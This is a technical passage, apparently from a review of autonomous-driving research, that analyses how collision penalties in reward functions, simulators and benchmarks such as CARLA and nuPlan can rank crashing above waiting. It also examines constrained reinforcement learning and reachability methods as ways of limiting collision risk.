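The indifference point treats all crashes alike, as do most collision penalties. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found that many reward functions use a flat penalty, while a few vary it between crashes. Some base the penalty on what the car hits. Others use the damage that the simulator calculates, which is very hard to obtain in real traffic. In a third kind, the penalty grows with the car's speed at impact, as in the crowd study.

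How well a speed-dependent penalty works depends on its constants. In Chae and colleagues' braking system, the penalty had such a large fixed part that it was almost the same at any speed. In the crowd study's formula, the penalty rises about 34-fold, from about 8,200 at 10 km/h to 278,000 at 60 km/h, so braking reduces it even when the car can no longer avoid the collision. But the formula uses only the car's own speed. Hitting a wall carries the same penalty as hitting a cyclist at the same speed, and a stopped car hit by an oncoming lorry receives the minimum penalty.

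Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a collision penalty that varies with severity and the type of road user, combined with a continuous penalty for risky situations such as a short time-to-collision. Delavari and colleagues' 2025 review of work in CARLA suggests that common practice is simpler. They define the usual collision term as a penalty for hitting vehicles, pedestrians or objects, without distinguishing between them. This term and a reward for keeping to a suitable speed are among the most common. The collision penalty applies once and the speed reward at every step, which is the same structure that caused the seven failures in the earlier audit. The review also labels some ways of ending an episode "fatal", but this only means that the car has failed, and it includes crossing a lane marking.

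Abouelazm and co-workers followed their own advice in a later paper, *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025). Its reward function gives 1 point for arriving in the right position and subtracts between 0.5 and 1 for a collision, depending on speed. If only these final rewards count and a parked car scores 0, the break-even success rate is between 33 and 50 per cent. The full reward also includes points for progress and a penalty at every step for coming too close to other vehicles or obstacles. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, it lowered collision rates by 21 per cent on average compared with other reward functions.

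The reward function also sets a fixed penalty of 1 for leaving the road. The penalty for a collision at half the top speed is 0.75, so the car is penalized less for hitting another car at that speed than for swerving onto an empty verge. A designer who sets each penalty separately can easily miss how the penalties compare when the car has to choose between two bad outcomes.

### Recent reward functions under the same test

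Li and Okhrin distinguish between road users in their final rewards. Arriving earns 25 points, hitting another vehicle costs 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist costs 15. Leaving the road also costs 15. A parked car scores 0. If nothing else counted, the break-even success rates would be

$$p_{\text{vehicle}} = \frac{10}{10+25} = \frac{10}{35} \approx 29\%, \qquad p_{\text{pedestrian}} = \frac{15}{15+25} = \frac{15}{40} = 37.5\%$$

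A car that reached its destination on four trips out of ten and hit a pedestrian on the other six would score better than one that stayed parked.

The rewards for speed and progress make it even easier for the car to offset the crash penalty. At each time step the car can earn up to 0.7 for driving at the desired speed, plus 0.1 per metre of progress. If the desired speed is 10 metres per second and the reward is given every tenth of a second, the car can earn 8 points a second, leaving aside a deduction for jerky motion. In two seconds it can earn 16 points, more than it loses by hitting a pedestrian. With these terms included, this reward function would also give a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked.

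But Li and Okhrin also hold the predicted risk under a separate limit. While the risk is above that limit, training increases the weight given to it, so the effective penalty for a dangerous manoeuvre can be much higher than the final rewards alone would make it. The break-even rates do apply to a version they trained on the reward alone for comparison, which posed the highest risk to other road users. How strict the full system is depends on the limit, and the limit's values of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0 are no easier to translate into deaths than a penalty of 15.

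*CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward. Its program proposes a short movement, a second network predicts whether it will lead to a collision, and if so the program proposes another. A drive without a collision scores up to 1 point, based on its progress relative to a recorded expert drive, while a collision scores −1 and standing still scores 0. The break-even success rate is therefore 50 per cent for a drive that would earn the full point.

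Choosing between two ways of driving is closer to what a car does in traffic. If the car makes full progress with a crash probability *c*, its expected score is (1 − *c*) − *c*, or 1 − 2*c*. If it makes 90 per cent of that progress with no risk, it scores 0.9. The faster option scores higher whenever *c* is below 5 per cent, so under this reward the last 10 per cent of progress justifies a crash in up to one drive out of 20. Guo and colleagues kept the reward to two terms because more would complicate training. The network that rejects dangerous movements adds protection that the reward doesn't provide. In simulations based on recorded traffic, their system had a collision rate more than 20 per cent below those of other learned planners.

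Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, train a policy on recorded drives, without practice in a simulator. They score the drives in pieces of 3.2 seconds. A piece scores −5 if the car hits anything, whether a person or a stationary object, or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area. A clean piece can earn about 27 points if the reward reaches 1 at each of its 32 steps, and standing still earns nothing. Over a single piece, driving therefore breaks even with standing still at a success rate of about 15 per cent.

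This figure leaves out the later rewards that a crash forfeits. With their discount factor, driving perfectly from now on is worth 100 points. Suppose the car can either go now, at some risk, or wait 3.2 seconds until the road is clear. Waiting reduces the 100 points to about 72. Going now yields 100 without a crash and −5 with one, so it has the higher expected score if the crash probability is below 26 per cent. In practice, the policy is probably much more cautious, because Selim and colleagues also reduce the reward when the time-to-collision gets short and keep the policy close to the recorded human driving.

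All four newer reward functions have lower break-even success rates, on the terms considered here, than the two that passed the first test in the 2021 audit. Four examples are too few to show what is typical. The designers also use safeguards, so the reward functions alone don't determine how often the cars crash. But a high return under these rewards doesn't show that a policy is safe enough for a public road.

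### When the car refuses to move

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. A car crashes constantly at the start of training. If the penalty is very large, the algorithm may learn to keep the car still, because that scores better than driving badly. The car then stops gaining the experience it needs to improve.

With 25 points for arriving and 0 for staying parked, a car that crashes in 30 per cent of its trips early in training scores better by staying parked if the crash penalty exceeds 58 points. Once it crashes in only 1 per cent of trips, staying parked scores better only if the penalty exceeds 2,475 points. The 2 million-point penalty needed to match the average US crash rate would keep the car parked in both cases.

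Knox and colleagues reply that the reward function should describe the task, which stays the same even while the learner is bad at it. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Because the low penalty is temporary, it doesn't change which policy is best under the final reward. They didn't test this argument in an experiment.

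A rising penalty would get the car moving, but the variance problem would return later in training. With one crash in 83,000 trips and a penalty of 2 million, crashes give the return a standard deviation of about 7,200 points, while the reward for arriving is 25. It is already common to start from a competent policy. Guo and colleagues and Selim and colleagues both first train their policies to imitate recorded drives, so the need to get an untrained car moving does less to justify their low penalties. Guo and colleagues still worry, however, that a planner might avoid collisions by moving very slowly.

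Other designers discourage standing still. Delavari and colleagues list 11 studies that end the episode when the car hasn't moved for some time, often 30 to 60 seconds, and some reward functions penalise a stationary car directly. This lowers the safety standard, because a car can crash more often and still score better than one that never moves. If Li and Okhrin subtracted 5 points for never moving, their break-even success rate for a car that hits a pedestrian on every failed trip would fall from 37.5 to 25 per cent.

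Penalties for waiting can also make a crash the higher-scoring choice in ordinary traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car whose route is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait. But if the car loses points for every second it waits, the total can eventually exceed the collision penalty, and driving into the obstacle then gives the higher return. In their 2025 design, Abouelazm and colleagues therefore end an episode at its time limit without a penalty. They still give progress a high weight, because if the weight were too low, the car might learn to stay where it is.

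### Putting a price on a death

Most of these difficulties come from adding metres, seconds and collisions together using hand-chosen weights. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money instead, so that the reward measures the expected gain or loss to everyone affected by the drive. Fuel and repairs already have prices. For deaths, the researchers point to the *value of a statistical life*, which government agencies use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

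This value comes from what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $116 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that figure in 2020 and revises it from time to time.

At the 2020 figure and the US average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected cost of deaths on a 10 km trip is about 79 cents. Suppose the trip is worth $15 to the passenger after all other costs. Driving then has a higher value than staying parked until the death rate reaches one in about 770,000 trips, which is 19 times the US average. Including the costs of injuries and damage would lower that break-even rate. Still, people value travel so much that even a carefully priced reward can rank driving below staying parked when it is dangerous enough,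 yet permit driving far more dangerous than average.

The price matters more when the car chooses between a faster and a safer way of driving. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, 79 cents is equivalent to 2.4 minutes, so a policy that doubled the average risk of death would score better if it saved more than 2.4 minutes on each 10 km trip. Many people would reject this trade even if they accepted the same price for deciding where to build a crash barrier.

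One reason is that the value applies to small risks spread over many people. It isn't the sum for which anyone would agree to die, so it may be a poor guide in the last second before an impact, when one particular person is likely to die. What people would pay also depends on what they can afford. Using separate values for different groups would lower the penalty for endangering poorer people, but using a single value for everyone departs from the individual preferences that are supposed to justify the method.

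Other consequences of a crash are hard to quantify. Knox and colleagues note that breaking traffic law can lead to fines, time in court or imprisonment, with no obvious way to convert between them. A reward that adds up gains and losses across everyone affected also doesn't distinguish between a passenger who accepts more risk to save two minutes and one who puts a pedestrian at risk to save the same time.

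## What simulators and benchmarks record about a collision

A designer can only penalise what the simulator reports or what they can calculate from its data. If the simulator reports only whether a crash happened, the designer has to work out its severity separately. The same limit applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of drives with a scoring rule. Researchers use them to compare policies trained in different places.

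### What the common simulators model

More detailed simulators generally run more slowly. CARLA is the most detailed of the common ones. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (*CARLA*, 2017) designed it for city driving. It can give a policy simulated readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. According to Delavari and colleagues, it also calculates wheel friction, suspension and the effect of the car's centre of mass. This detail takes computing time, so CARLA is slow for a method that needs millions of trials.

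PufferDrive leaves most of this out. Its cars receive the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, and their movement follows a *kinematic bicycle model*, which calculates a car's path from its speed and steering angle without calculating forces. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that PufferDrive runs roughly 9,000 times as fast as nuPlan, a benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded human driving in four cities. At that ratio, an hour of training in PufferDrive would take just over a year in nuPlan. Waymax, which starts from scenes that Waymo's cars recorded, is also built for speed, but Distelzweig and colleagues consider it too slow for training on this scale.

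MetaDrive and highway-env are lighter tools that run on an ordinary computer. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) used MetaDrive to rebuild recorded Waymo and nuPlan scenes, and gave the policy 120 lidar-like distance readings with a range of 50 metres. The standard highway-env scenes contain cars but no pedestrians, so their crash rates can't measure risk to pedestrians.

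*HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) adds 4,730 recorded human movements, including jaywalking and hesitant crossings, to CARLA to simulate dangerous encounters with pedestrians. The benchmark spreads these movements over 110 routes.

| Tool | What it simulates | Other road users | Relative speed | At contact | Severity output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Cameras, lidar, radar; friction and suspension | Rule-based cars, scripted pedestrians | Low | Physics engine pushes the bodies apart; a leaderboard drive continues | Impulse, but no injury estimate |
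| HABIT | As CARLA | As CARLA, but pedestrians use recorded human movements | Low | As CARLA | Probability of serious injury, from impact speed |
| MetaDrive | Distance readings or camera images; simplified car physics | Log replay or reactive cars | Medium | Sets a crash flag | None |
| highway-env | Positions and speeds; bicycle model | Reactive rule-based cars | Medium | Marks the car as crashed and ends the episode | None |
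| nuPlan | Positions from recordings; bicycle model | Log replay, or reactive cars among replayed pedestrians | Low | Boxes overlap; the scene continues | Speed lost, recorded but not scored |
| Waymax | Positions from recordings; simple motion models | Log replay or reactive cars | High | Boxes overlap | None |
| PufferDrive | Positions and road outlines; bicycle model | Learned, rule-based or replayed cars; replayed pedestrians and cyclists | Very high | Boxes overlap; the car disappears | None |

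The "boxes" are *bounding boxes*, rectangles that enclose each road user and only approximate its shape. nuPlan's box for the ego vehicle is slightly too large, and *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) found that CARLA's boxes for light poles extend over the lane. A simulator can therefore record a collision when a real car would have passed without contact.

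CARLA comes closest to measuring force. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, its collision detector returns the time, the place, the other party and an impulse. An impulse is a force multiplied by the time it acts, and dividing it by a body's mass gives that body's change in velocity:

$$\Delta v = \frac{J}{m}$$

When the 1,500 kg car from the first section hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impulse *J* is about 990 newton-seconds. Dividing by 75 gives the pedestrian's delta-v of 13.2 metres per second, or 48 km/h, and dividing by 1,500 gives the car's, 2 km/h. A researcher could therefore estimate the severity for both sides from the impulse CARLA reports, provided the simulated masses are realistic. The detector issues a new event for every frame of contact, so the researcher would have to add up the impulses.

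Commercial software can do this step. Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics* describes functions that calculate delta-v and the direction of the force for both bodies, then assign each a severity class from S0 to S3. When a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user, the class depends on the vehicle's speed. Users of the research simulators can also log the speed at impact, but the usual score doesn't include it.

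### One score for a fatal impact and a slow bump

CARLA has a public leaderboard that ranks driving systems by their *driving score*. For each route, the score is the percentage of the distance completed, *R*, multiplied by an infraction penalty, *P*. Despite its name, the penalty is 1 for a perfect drive and shrinks towards 0 as infractions mount up. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules for the current version, define it as

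$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type *j* and $c_j$ is the factor for that type. The factor is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting another vehicle and 0.60 for hitting a static object. Running a red light has a factor of 0.40, and running a stop sign 0.25.

If a car completes its route but hits one pedestrian, *P* is 1/(1 + 1.0), or 0.5, and the driving score is 50. The formula doesn't include speed, so the score is the same whether the car hit the pedestrian at 5 km/h or 60 km/h.

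Ramesh and colleagues' benchmark shows how different those two impacts are. It uses a formula from a US government study for the probability that a pedestrian suffers a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on the six-level Abbreviated Injury Scale:

$$P_{\text{serious}}(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,3.164 - 0.288v}}$$

with the impact speed *v* in metres per second. At 60 km/h the probability is 84 per cent, and at 5 km/h it is 6 per cent. (The curve never reaches zero: it gives 4 per cent even for a stationary car, so it overstates the harm of the gentlest contacts.)

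Other combinations produce stranger results:

| What happens on the route | Sum of factors | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian at 60 km/h, finishes | 1.0 | 50 |
| Touches a pedestrian at 5 km/h, finishes | 1.0 | 50 |
| Runs four stop signs, finishes | 1.0 | 50 |
| Bumps a car at 5 km/h and runs a red light, finishes | 1.1 | 47.6 |
| Stops for good at the halfway point, no infractions | 0 | 50 |

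Under this metric, a car that kills a pedestrian can score higher than one that scratches a bumper and runs a red light. The 180-second limit on standing still matters most for a policy trained to raise the score, because exceeding it ends the route, while hitting a pedestrian does not. If a pedestrian permanently blocked the way before the halfway point, driving through them and finishing the route would score higher than waiting.

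Each further collision also lowers the score by less than the one before. Hitting one pedestrian takes 50 points off the score for a completed route, a second takes off 16.7 and a third 8.3. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* penalized repeated collisions more heavily. It multiplied the score by 0.50 each time the car hit a pedestrian, so two collisions left 25 points instead of 33. Driving scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, because identical driving can score differently.

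HABIT reports severity as an average, which can hide a fatal crash. The average serious-injury risk is 12 per cent both for ten collisions at about 15 km/h and for nine contacts with a stationary car plus one impact at 60 km/h. A benchmark would have to publish the distribution of impact speeds to distinguish the two cases. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* argues more broadly that existing metrics generally can't compare the severity of different failures.

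### Who counts as at fault

CARLA's formula has no exception for collisions that others cause. Sisask and colleagues reviewed the collisions of one of their policies on three sets of CARLA routes. The policy collided with other vehicles 15 times. In three of these collisions another car hit it from behind, in one an oncoming car had strayed into its lane, and in one the route began with the car already touching another. The only pedestrian it hit had appeared on the road just in front of it. So a third of the vehicle collisions, and arguably the pedestrian one, reveal little about how the policy drives.

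nuPlan deals with this by counting only at-fault collisions. It tests a planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, in scenes of up to 15 seconds and gives each scene a score between 0 and 1. Under the rules published by nuPlan (2023), the ego vehicle is at fault if

- it hits something that is standing still,
- its front hits a moving road user, or
- its side touches a moving road user while it is not fully inside one lane, for example during a lane change.

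The self-driving car is not at fault if it was stationary, was hit from behind, or was in a side collision while keeping to its lane. An at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist sets the score for the scene to 0. Hitting one object, such as a traffic cone, halves the score, and hitting a second sets it to 0.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, explain that the benchmark needs this rule because most of its road users don't react to the ego vehicle. The rule sorts collisions only roughly and doesn't determine legal fault. If a pedestrian jumps in front of the car too late for anyone to brake, the collision counts as the car's fault. The car isn't counted at fault if it sideswipes a cyclist while staying in its own lane, or if it provokes a rear-end crash by braking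 for no reason. A planner with no at-fault collisions may therefore still have been in crashes that would kill someone.

A scene scores 0 if the car collides, but also if it strays more than 0.3 metres off the drivable area or covers less than 20 per cent of the distance the recorded human driver did. A car that kills a pedestrian thus gets the same score as one that stays put. Where waiting would mean missing the 20 per cent mark, going ahead has a higher expected score than waiting at any crash probability below 100 per cent. Knox and colleagues' comparison with a parked car would expose the same flaw here as in the reward functions. The flaw does no harm in scenes where the human driver also waited, because the required distance is then short.

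nuPlan does penalise near misses. If the time-to-collision falls below 0.95 seconds, an otherwise perfect scene drops from 1 to 0.69. It also records how much velocity the collision took away, separately for vulnerable road users, vehicles and objects, but leaves this out of the score. If the figure is the ego vehicle's own loss of velocity, it would be misleading for pedestrians, since a car barely slows down when it hits one.

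Researchers who train policies often add their own rules to the simulator's. In the MetaDrive experiments by Keswani and Bhattacharyya, hitting a vehicle, hitting a pedestrian and leaving the road each have a cost of 2. Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark for PufferDrive follows nuPlan's approach and reduces the score to 0 if the vehicle has an at-fault collision, leaves the road or fails to reach the goal.

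### Traffic that replays and traffic that reacts

In log replay, every other road user repeats what it did when the recording car drove past. This is realistic as long as the ego vehicle does what the recording car did. Once it departs from that, the replay can produce collisions that real road users might have avoided and miss conflicts that would have occurred. If the ego vehicle drives more slowly than the recording car, the replayed car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have braked. If the recording car slowed down to let a pedestrian cross and the ego vehicle doesn't, the replayed pedestrian walks into its path without reacting. The replay misses other conflicts because a driver who gave way to the recording car will give way again, even if the ego vehicle drives aggressively.

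The usual alternative is the *Intelligent Driver Model*, a formula that sets the acceleration of a car following another:

$$\text{acceleration} = a \times \left(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (g_{\text{wanted}}/g)^2\right)$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, *g* the gap to the car in front and $g_{\text{wanted}}$ the desired gap. The constant *a* is the car's maximum acceleration, and δ controls how its acceleration falls as it nears the desired speed. With the settings that Dauner and colleagues list, the desired gap is 16 metres for a car travelling at 10 metres per second behind another at the same speed. If the gap shrinks to 8 metres and the car is at its desired speed, it brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

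Such a driver responds instantly, is never distracted, follows the centre of its lane and rarely does anything unexpected. In nuPlan's reactive mode, only the vehicles behave this way, while pedestrians still follow the recording. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that vehicles like these make the test too easy. On a widely used set of nuPlan scenes, a rule-based planner that follows the lane and checks 15 options for collisions scores 92 out of 100.

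A planner's score depends on how the simulated traffic around it behaves. When Distelzweig and colleagues tested that planner in 1,000 busier scenes, it scored 34 among aggressive drivers and 17 among cautious ones, who blocked its way by hesitating. They also rated how closely several traffic models matched human driving. Recorded traffic scored 0.80 on this scale, a model trained to imitate it scored 0.74, and the Intelligent Driver Model scored 0.67. A policy trained among copies of itself, as in large self-play experiments such as Gigaflow, may learn to handle little besides its own style of driving.

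HABIT shows how much collision rates depend on the way simulated pedestrians behave. Ramesh and colleagues tested three existing driving systems, all trained mainly by imitation, that had few or no collisions per kilometre on CARLA's leaderboard. With HABIT's pedestrians, they had between 5.2 and 7.4 collisions per kilometre. The best of them, InterFuser, had learned to predict that pedestrians would cross from the right. When all the pedestrians crossed from the left, it had 8.4 collisions per kilometre, and when they all stood still, 64 per cent of its braking was unnecessary.

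These rates come from a stress test and aren't forecasts for a real street. If the reported injury risk is an average over collisions, the worst of the three systems would seriously injure about one pedestrian per kilometre. The simulated pedestrians' movements come from recordings of people in everyday activities, mostly without a car approaching. The software steers them around walls and parked vehicles but lets them walk into moving ones, whereas many real people would stop or jump back.

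### What happens to people, and what happens next

None of the research tools in the table models the people inside the cars. A policy that often brakes so hard that other vehicles run into it could injure its own passengers, but the results would not include an injury estimate for them or the effect of seat belts. HABIT's formula covers only pedestrians and uses only the car's speed, so it doesn't distinguish between a child and an adult, or between a low bonnet and the high front of a van.

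The tools also record little about what happens after the first contact, though what a car does then can determine how badly someone is hurt. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian it had already hit. PufferDrive removes the cars involved in a collision, so nothing can crash into the wreck. nuPlan leaves a struck road user out of all later measurements, so driving over the same person again would not register. CARLA continues to simulate the physics after a crash, but its leaderboard's formula counts collisions without measuring whether the car stopped to avoid further harm.

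Perception failures are missing for a different reason. Like the crosswalk simulations, nuPlan, Waymax and PufferDrive give the policy the positions of other road users, so it normally can't fail to detect anyone. The exception is an artefact of nuPlan's recordings. Dauner and colleagues note that a nuPlan planner receives data only on road users that the recording car could detect, so some appear abruptly right in front of it. CARLA can simulate sensors, but its default noise settings for satellite positioning, motion sensors and lidar distances are zero. Its lidar does drop 45 per cent of its points at random. Losing scattered points is a milder problem than failing to recognise a person, and a policy that copes well with random noise may never have encountered that failure.

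### From the simulator to the road

To check a simulator directly, researchers would run the same policy through the same scenes in the simulator and on a test track, then compare how often it crashes or nearly crashes. Deaths are too rare to compare, so they would have to rely on near misses, minor contacts and tests with dummies. The evidence for the tools described here is less direct.

Replaying human drives is one way to check a benchmark for false collisions, because what happened on the road is known. Dauner and colleagues replayed the recorded movements of nuPlan's human drivers through the benchmark. The drivers had presumably not hit anyone, but the replays scored 99 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. Dauner and colleagues' planner scored 98. Given the rounding, half or more of its apparent collisions could come from errors in the recorded positions and bounding boxes.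 Keswani and Bhattacharyya found a similar effect in MetaDrive, where replayed human drives in the Waymo scenes incurred an average safety cost of 0.16. Errors of this size make little difference when a policy crashes in one scene out of 10, but they obscure the crash rate of a policy that crashes in one out of 1,000.

Moving a policy between simulators is another partial check. Sisask and colleagues trained a policy in PufferDrive on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they want to use it in a real car. At first the simulated cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, because nothing in the simulator limited their grip. They added a friction limit and varied it between cars. They also varied each car's response to steering and acceleration commands by up to 10 per cent. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, the second simulator, because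 they steered too much or too little.

A real car differs from both simulators in tyre wear, road surface and the delay between command and response. A policy that fails when the steering responds slightly differently in another simulator can't have learned a margin of safety that would carry over to the street. The friction limit affects the severity of collisions as well as their frequency. With unlimited grip, a simulated car can swerve or brake to avoid a pedestrian whom a real car would skid into, and the simulator would record neither the impact nor its speed.

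## Simulation experiments that limit risk by constraints and action checks

A designer can set a separate limit on collisions, as Li and Okhrin do for predicted risk, instead of including collisions in the reward. The designer then has to decide how many collisions are acceptable, rather than how many metres of progress should offset one collision. Another option is to check each action just before the car carries it out. Researchers have tested both approaches in simulation, and some combine them.

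### A limit on the average cost

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of situations (called states), a set of actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a second score, the cost, and a limit *d* on it. The task is to find the policy π that solves

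$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return and $J_c$ is the expected sum of costs over an episode, usually discounted in the same way as rewards.

Most methods merge the two scores into one formula, the *Lagrangian*, using a multiplier λ that can't be negative:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

Training changes the policy to push *L* up, while a separate rule changes λ to push *L* down. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and a large enough λ can make *L* as low as one likes, so that policy can't be the solution. If the policy stays under the limit, *L* is lowest at λ = 0. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest return among those that keep to the limit. Since *L* changes with λ at a rate of $-(J_c - d)$, the rule for pushing it down is

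$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\right)$$

where η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds its limit and falls otherwise.

Suppose each collision counts as 1, without discounting, and the limit is 0.02, or two collisions per 100 episodes. Suppose also that η is 100 and λ starts at 10, the collision penalty in the crosswalk scheme of Trumpp and colleagues. In that scheme, driving on gained 0.5 points over waiting, so it scored better whenever the chance of a collision was below 0.5/λ.

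| Update | Measured collision rate | Change in λ | New λ | Driving on scores better below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 10 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.10 | +8 | 18 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 0.05 | +3 | 21 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.01 | −1 | 20 | 2.5% |

The multiplier is in effect a collision penalty that the algorithm tunes, whereas the teams in the audit by Knox and colleagues tuned their penalties by hand.

The second update raised the multiplier λ even though the collision rate had just halved. The rule adds up past excesses and ignores the trend, so λ can overshoot, make the car drive too cautiously, and then fall until collisions return. Zhang and colleagues warn that this kind of training is prone to large oscillations. One remedy, PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control from engineering, sets the multiplier from the present excess, the accumulated excess, and any recent rise in the collision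 rate. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust each training step to reduce the conflict between reward and safety.

### What a policy within the limit can still do

The limit applies to an average over episodes, so a policy that meets a limit of 0.02 can still hit something in one episode out of 50. A cost of 1 for every collision ignores severity, as a flat penalty does, and a cost that grew with severity would still be averaged over episodes. Because slowing down usually reduces reward, training also tends to produce policies that collide about as often as the limit allows.

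Discounting loosens the limit further, because a collision ten seconds into an episode may count for only 37 per cent as much as one at the start. If all collisions happened that late, the car could crash in 5.5 per cent of episodes and still meet the limit of 0.02.

Setting the limit to zero could solve this. Zhang and colleagues point out that if costs are never negative, a limit of zero has to hold at every step, because a single positive cost raises the average above zero. But with *d* = 0, the update rule can raise λ but never lower it, so the penalty may grow until the car hardly moves. The algorithm also has to estimate from samples whether the average cost is zero. After 1,000 episodes without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent.

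Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, write that these methods often fail to eliminate violations, because the signal that marks violations becomes sparse as violations become rare. They tested several learners at junctions and on longer routes in SUMO, a traffic simulator. A standard learner collided in 12 per cent of episodes on average, and the same learner with a Lagrangian limit collided in 10 per cent, a difference well within the spread of the results. Their own learner, which also predicts how other drivers will respond, collided in 4 per cent.

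A car can also keep its safety penalties low by making little progress. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared methods in the MetaDrive simulator on roads with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. Each collision or departure from the lane added a penalty of 1. An unconstrained learner reached its destination in 71 per cent of drives, with an average penalty of 15.25. One Lagrangian method cut the average penalty to 1.57 but reached its destination in only 27 per cent of drives.

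Hu, Chen and colleagues argue that a limit on the total cost doesn't ensure that the car is safe at every moment, so they added a second constraint with its own multiplier. For this constraint, a network predicts whether the car will stay out of dangerous states, such as those with a short time-to-collision, over the next five steps. The resulting policy reached its destination in 91 per cent of drives, at an average cost of 1.31. At roundabouts and junctions its costs were slightly higher than those of one rival method, which they attribute to other cars running into the ego vehicle while it waited to give way.

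### States from which a crash is still avoidable

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) on a surface about as slippery as packed snow, with a friction coefficient of 0.3, can brake at roughly 2.9 metres per second squared and needs 38 metres to stop. If a wall blocks the whole road 30 metres ahead, the crash is already unavoidable, but a cost function that counts only contact stays at zero until the impact about two seconds later.

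*Reachability* analysis identifies such states in advance. Let *h*(*x*) be negative when the state *x* is safe and positive when it isn't, for instance when the outlines of two vehicles overlap. The value of a state is then

$$V(x) = \min_\pi \max_t h(x_t)$$

which is the worst moment of the drive under the best available driving. If *V*(*x*) is zero or less, the car can still avoid a crash. Because the formula takes a maximum over time instead of a sum, many safe seconds can't offset one dangerous moment. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a stricter version, also assumes that disturbances such as bumps in the road do the worst they can.

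Exact calculation is practical only for simple descriptions of a car, because a grid with 100 values for each of six quantities has a trillion cells. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a network to estimate the value from real driving. Five professional drivers performed more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres around a stationary obstacle. Adding mirrored and shifted copies brought the total to about 4.4 million data points. Their measure *h* covers loss of control as well as collision, since a car that swerves around an obstacle may then spin.

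The estimated value served as the cost in a constrained Markov decision process. This cost was zero while the car could still stay safe and rose towards 1 as the car moved further outside the safe set. The discounted total cost was limited to 1.0. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that spent 1 per cent of its time at full cost would just meet that limit.

In the simulation, the car had to steer around a stationary obstacle on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, then return to its lane. A separate controller regulated the speed. Jiang and colleagues compared their full method with two reduced versions, using ten random seeds for each.

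| Cost signal | Multiplier rule | Avoided the obstacle | Completed the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reachability | PID | 100% | 100% |
| Present danger only | PID | 100% | 70% |
| Estimated reachability | Plain update | 100% | 90% |

Completing the manoeuvre also required the car to stay on the road and avoid turning too far sideways. The failures could therefore be serious on a real road, even though the results count them as collision-free. The results are consistent with the argument for looking ahead, but if each seed represents one run, a difference of ten successes to seven would arise by chance about one time in five. Ten runs without a collision are also compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26 per cent.

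The learned safe set offers weaker protection than the theoretical one, which accounts for the worst possible disturbance. The training formula uses only what happened next in the recorded data, so a patch of ice that none of the drivers met would not affect the estimate.

Jiang and colleagues also ran the policy in a production car on a slippery test site at about 15 metres per second, with electronic stability control switched off. Compared with a conventional planner, the policy reduced the car's peak rate of rotation from 32.1 to 15.5 degrees per second. The comparison covers one kind of manoeuvre around a stationary obstacle.

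### Predicting the next violation

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested a simpler way of looking ahead, called predictive safety representations. After each training drive, the program labels every moment with the number of steps until the car next collides or leaves the road. A network learns to predict that number up to 60 steps ahead, and the policy receives the prediction as extra input. The network predicts what will happen under the current policy, whereas reachability concerns what the best possible driving could still avoid.

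They added the predictions to five constrained learning algorithms and tested each on 1,000 recorded Waymo scenes and 1,000 nuPlan scenes. Each collision or road departure had a cost of 2. The table shows each result without the predictions first, then with them. Success means reaching the destination, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change in either direction.

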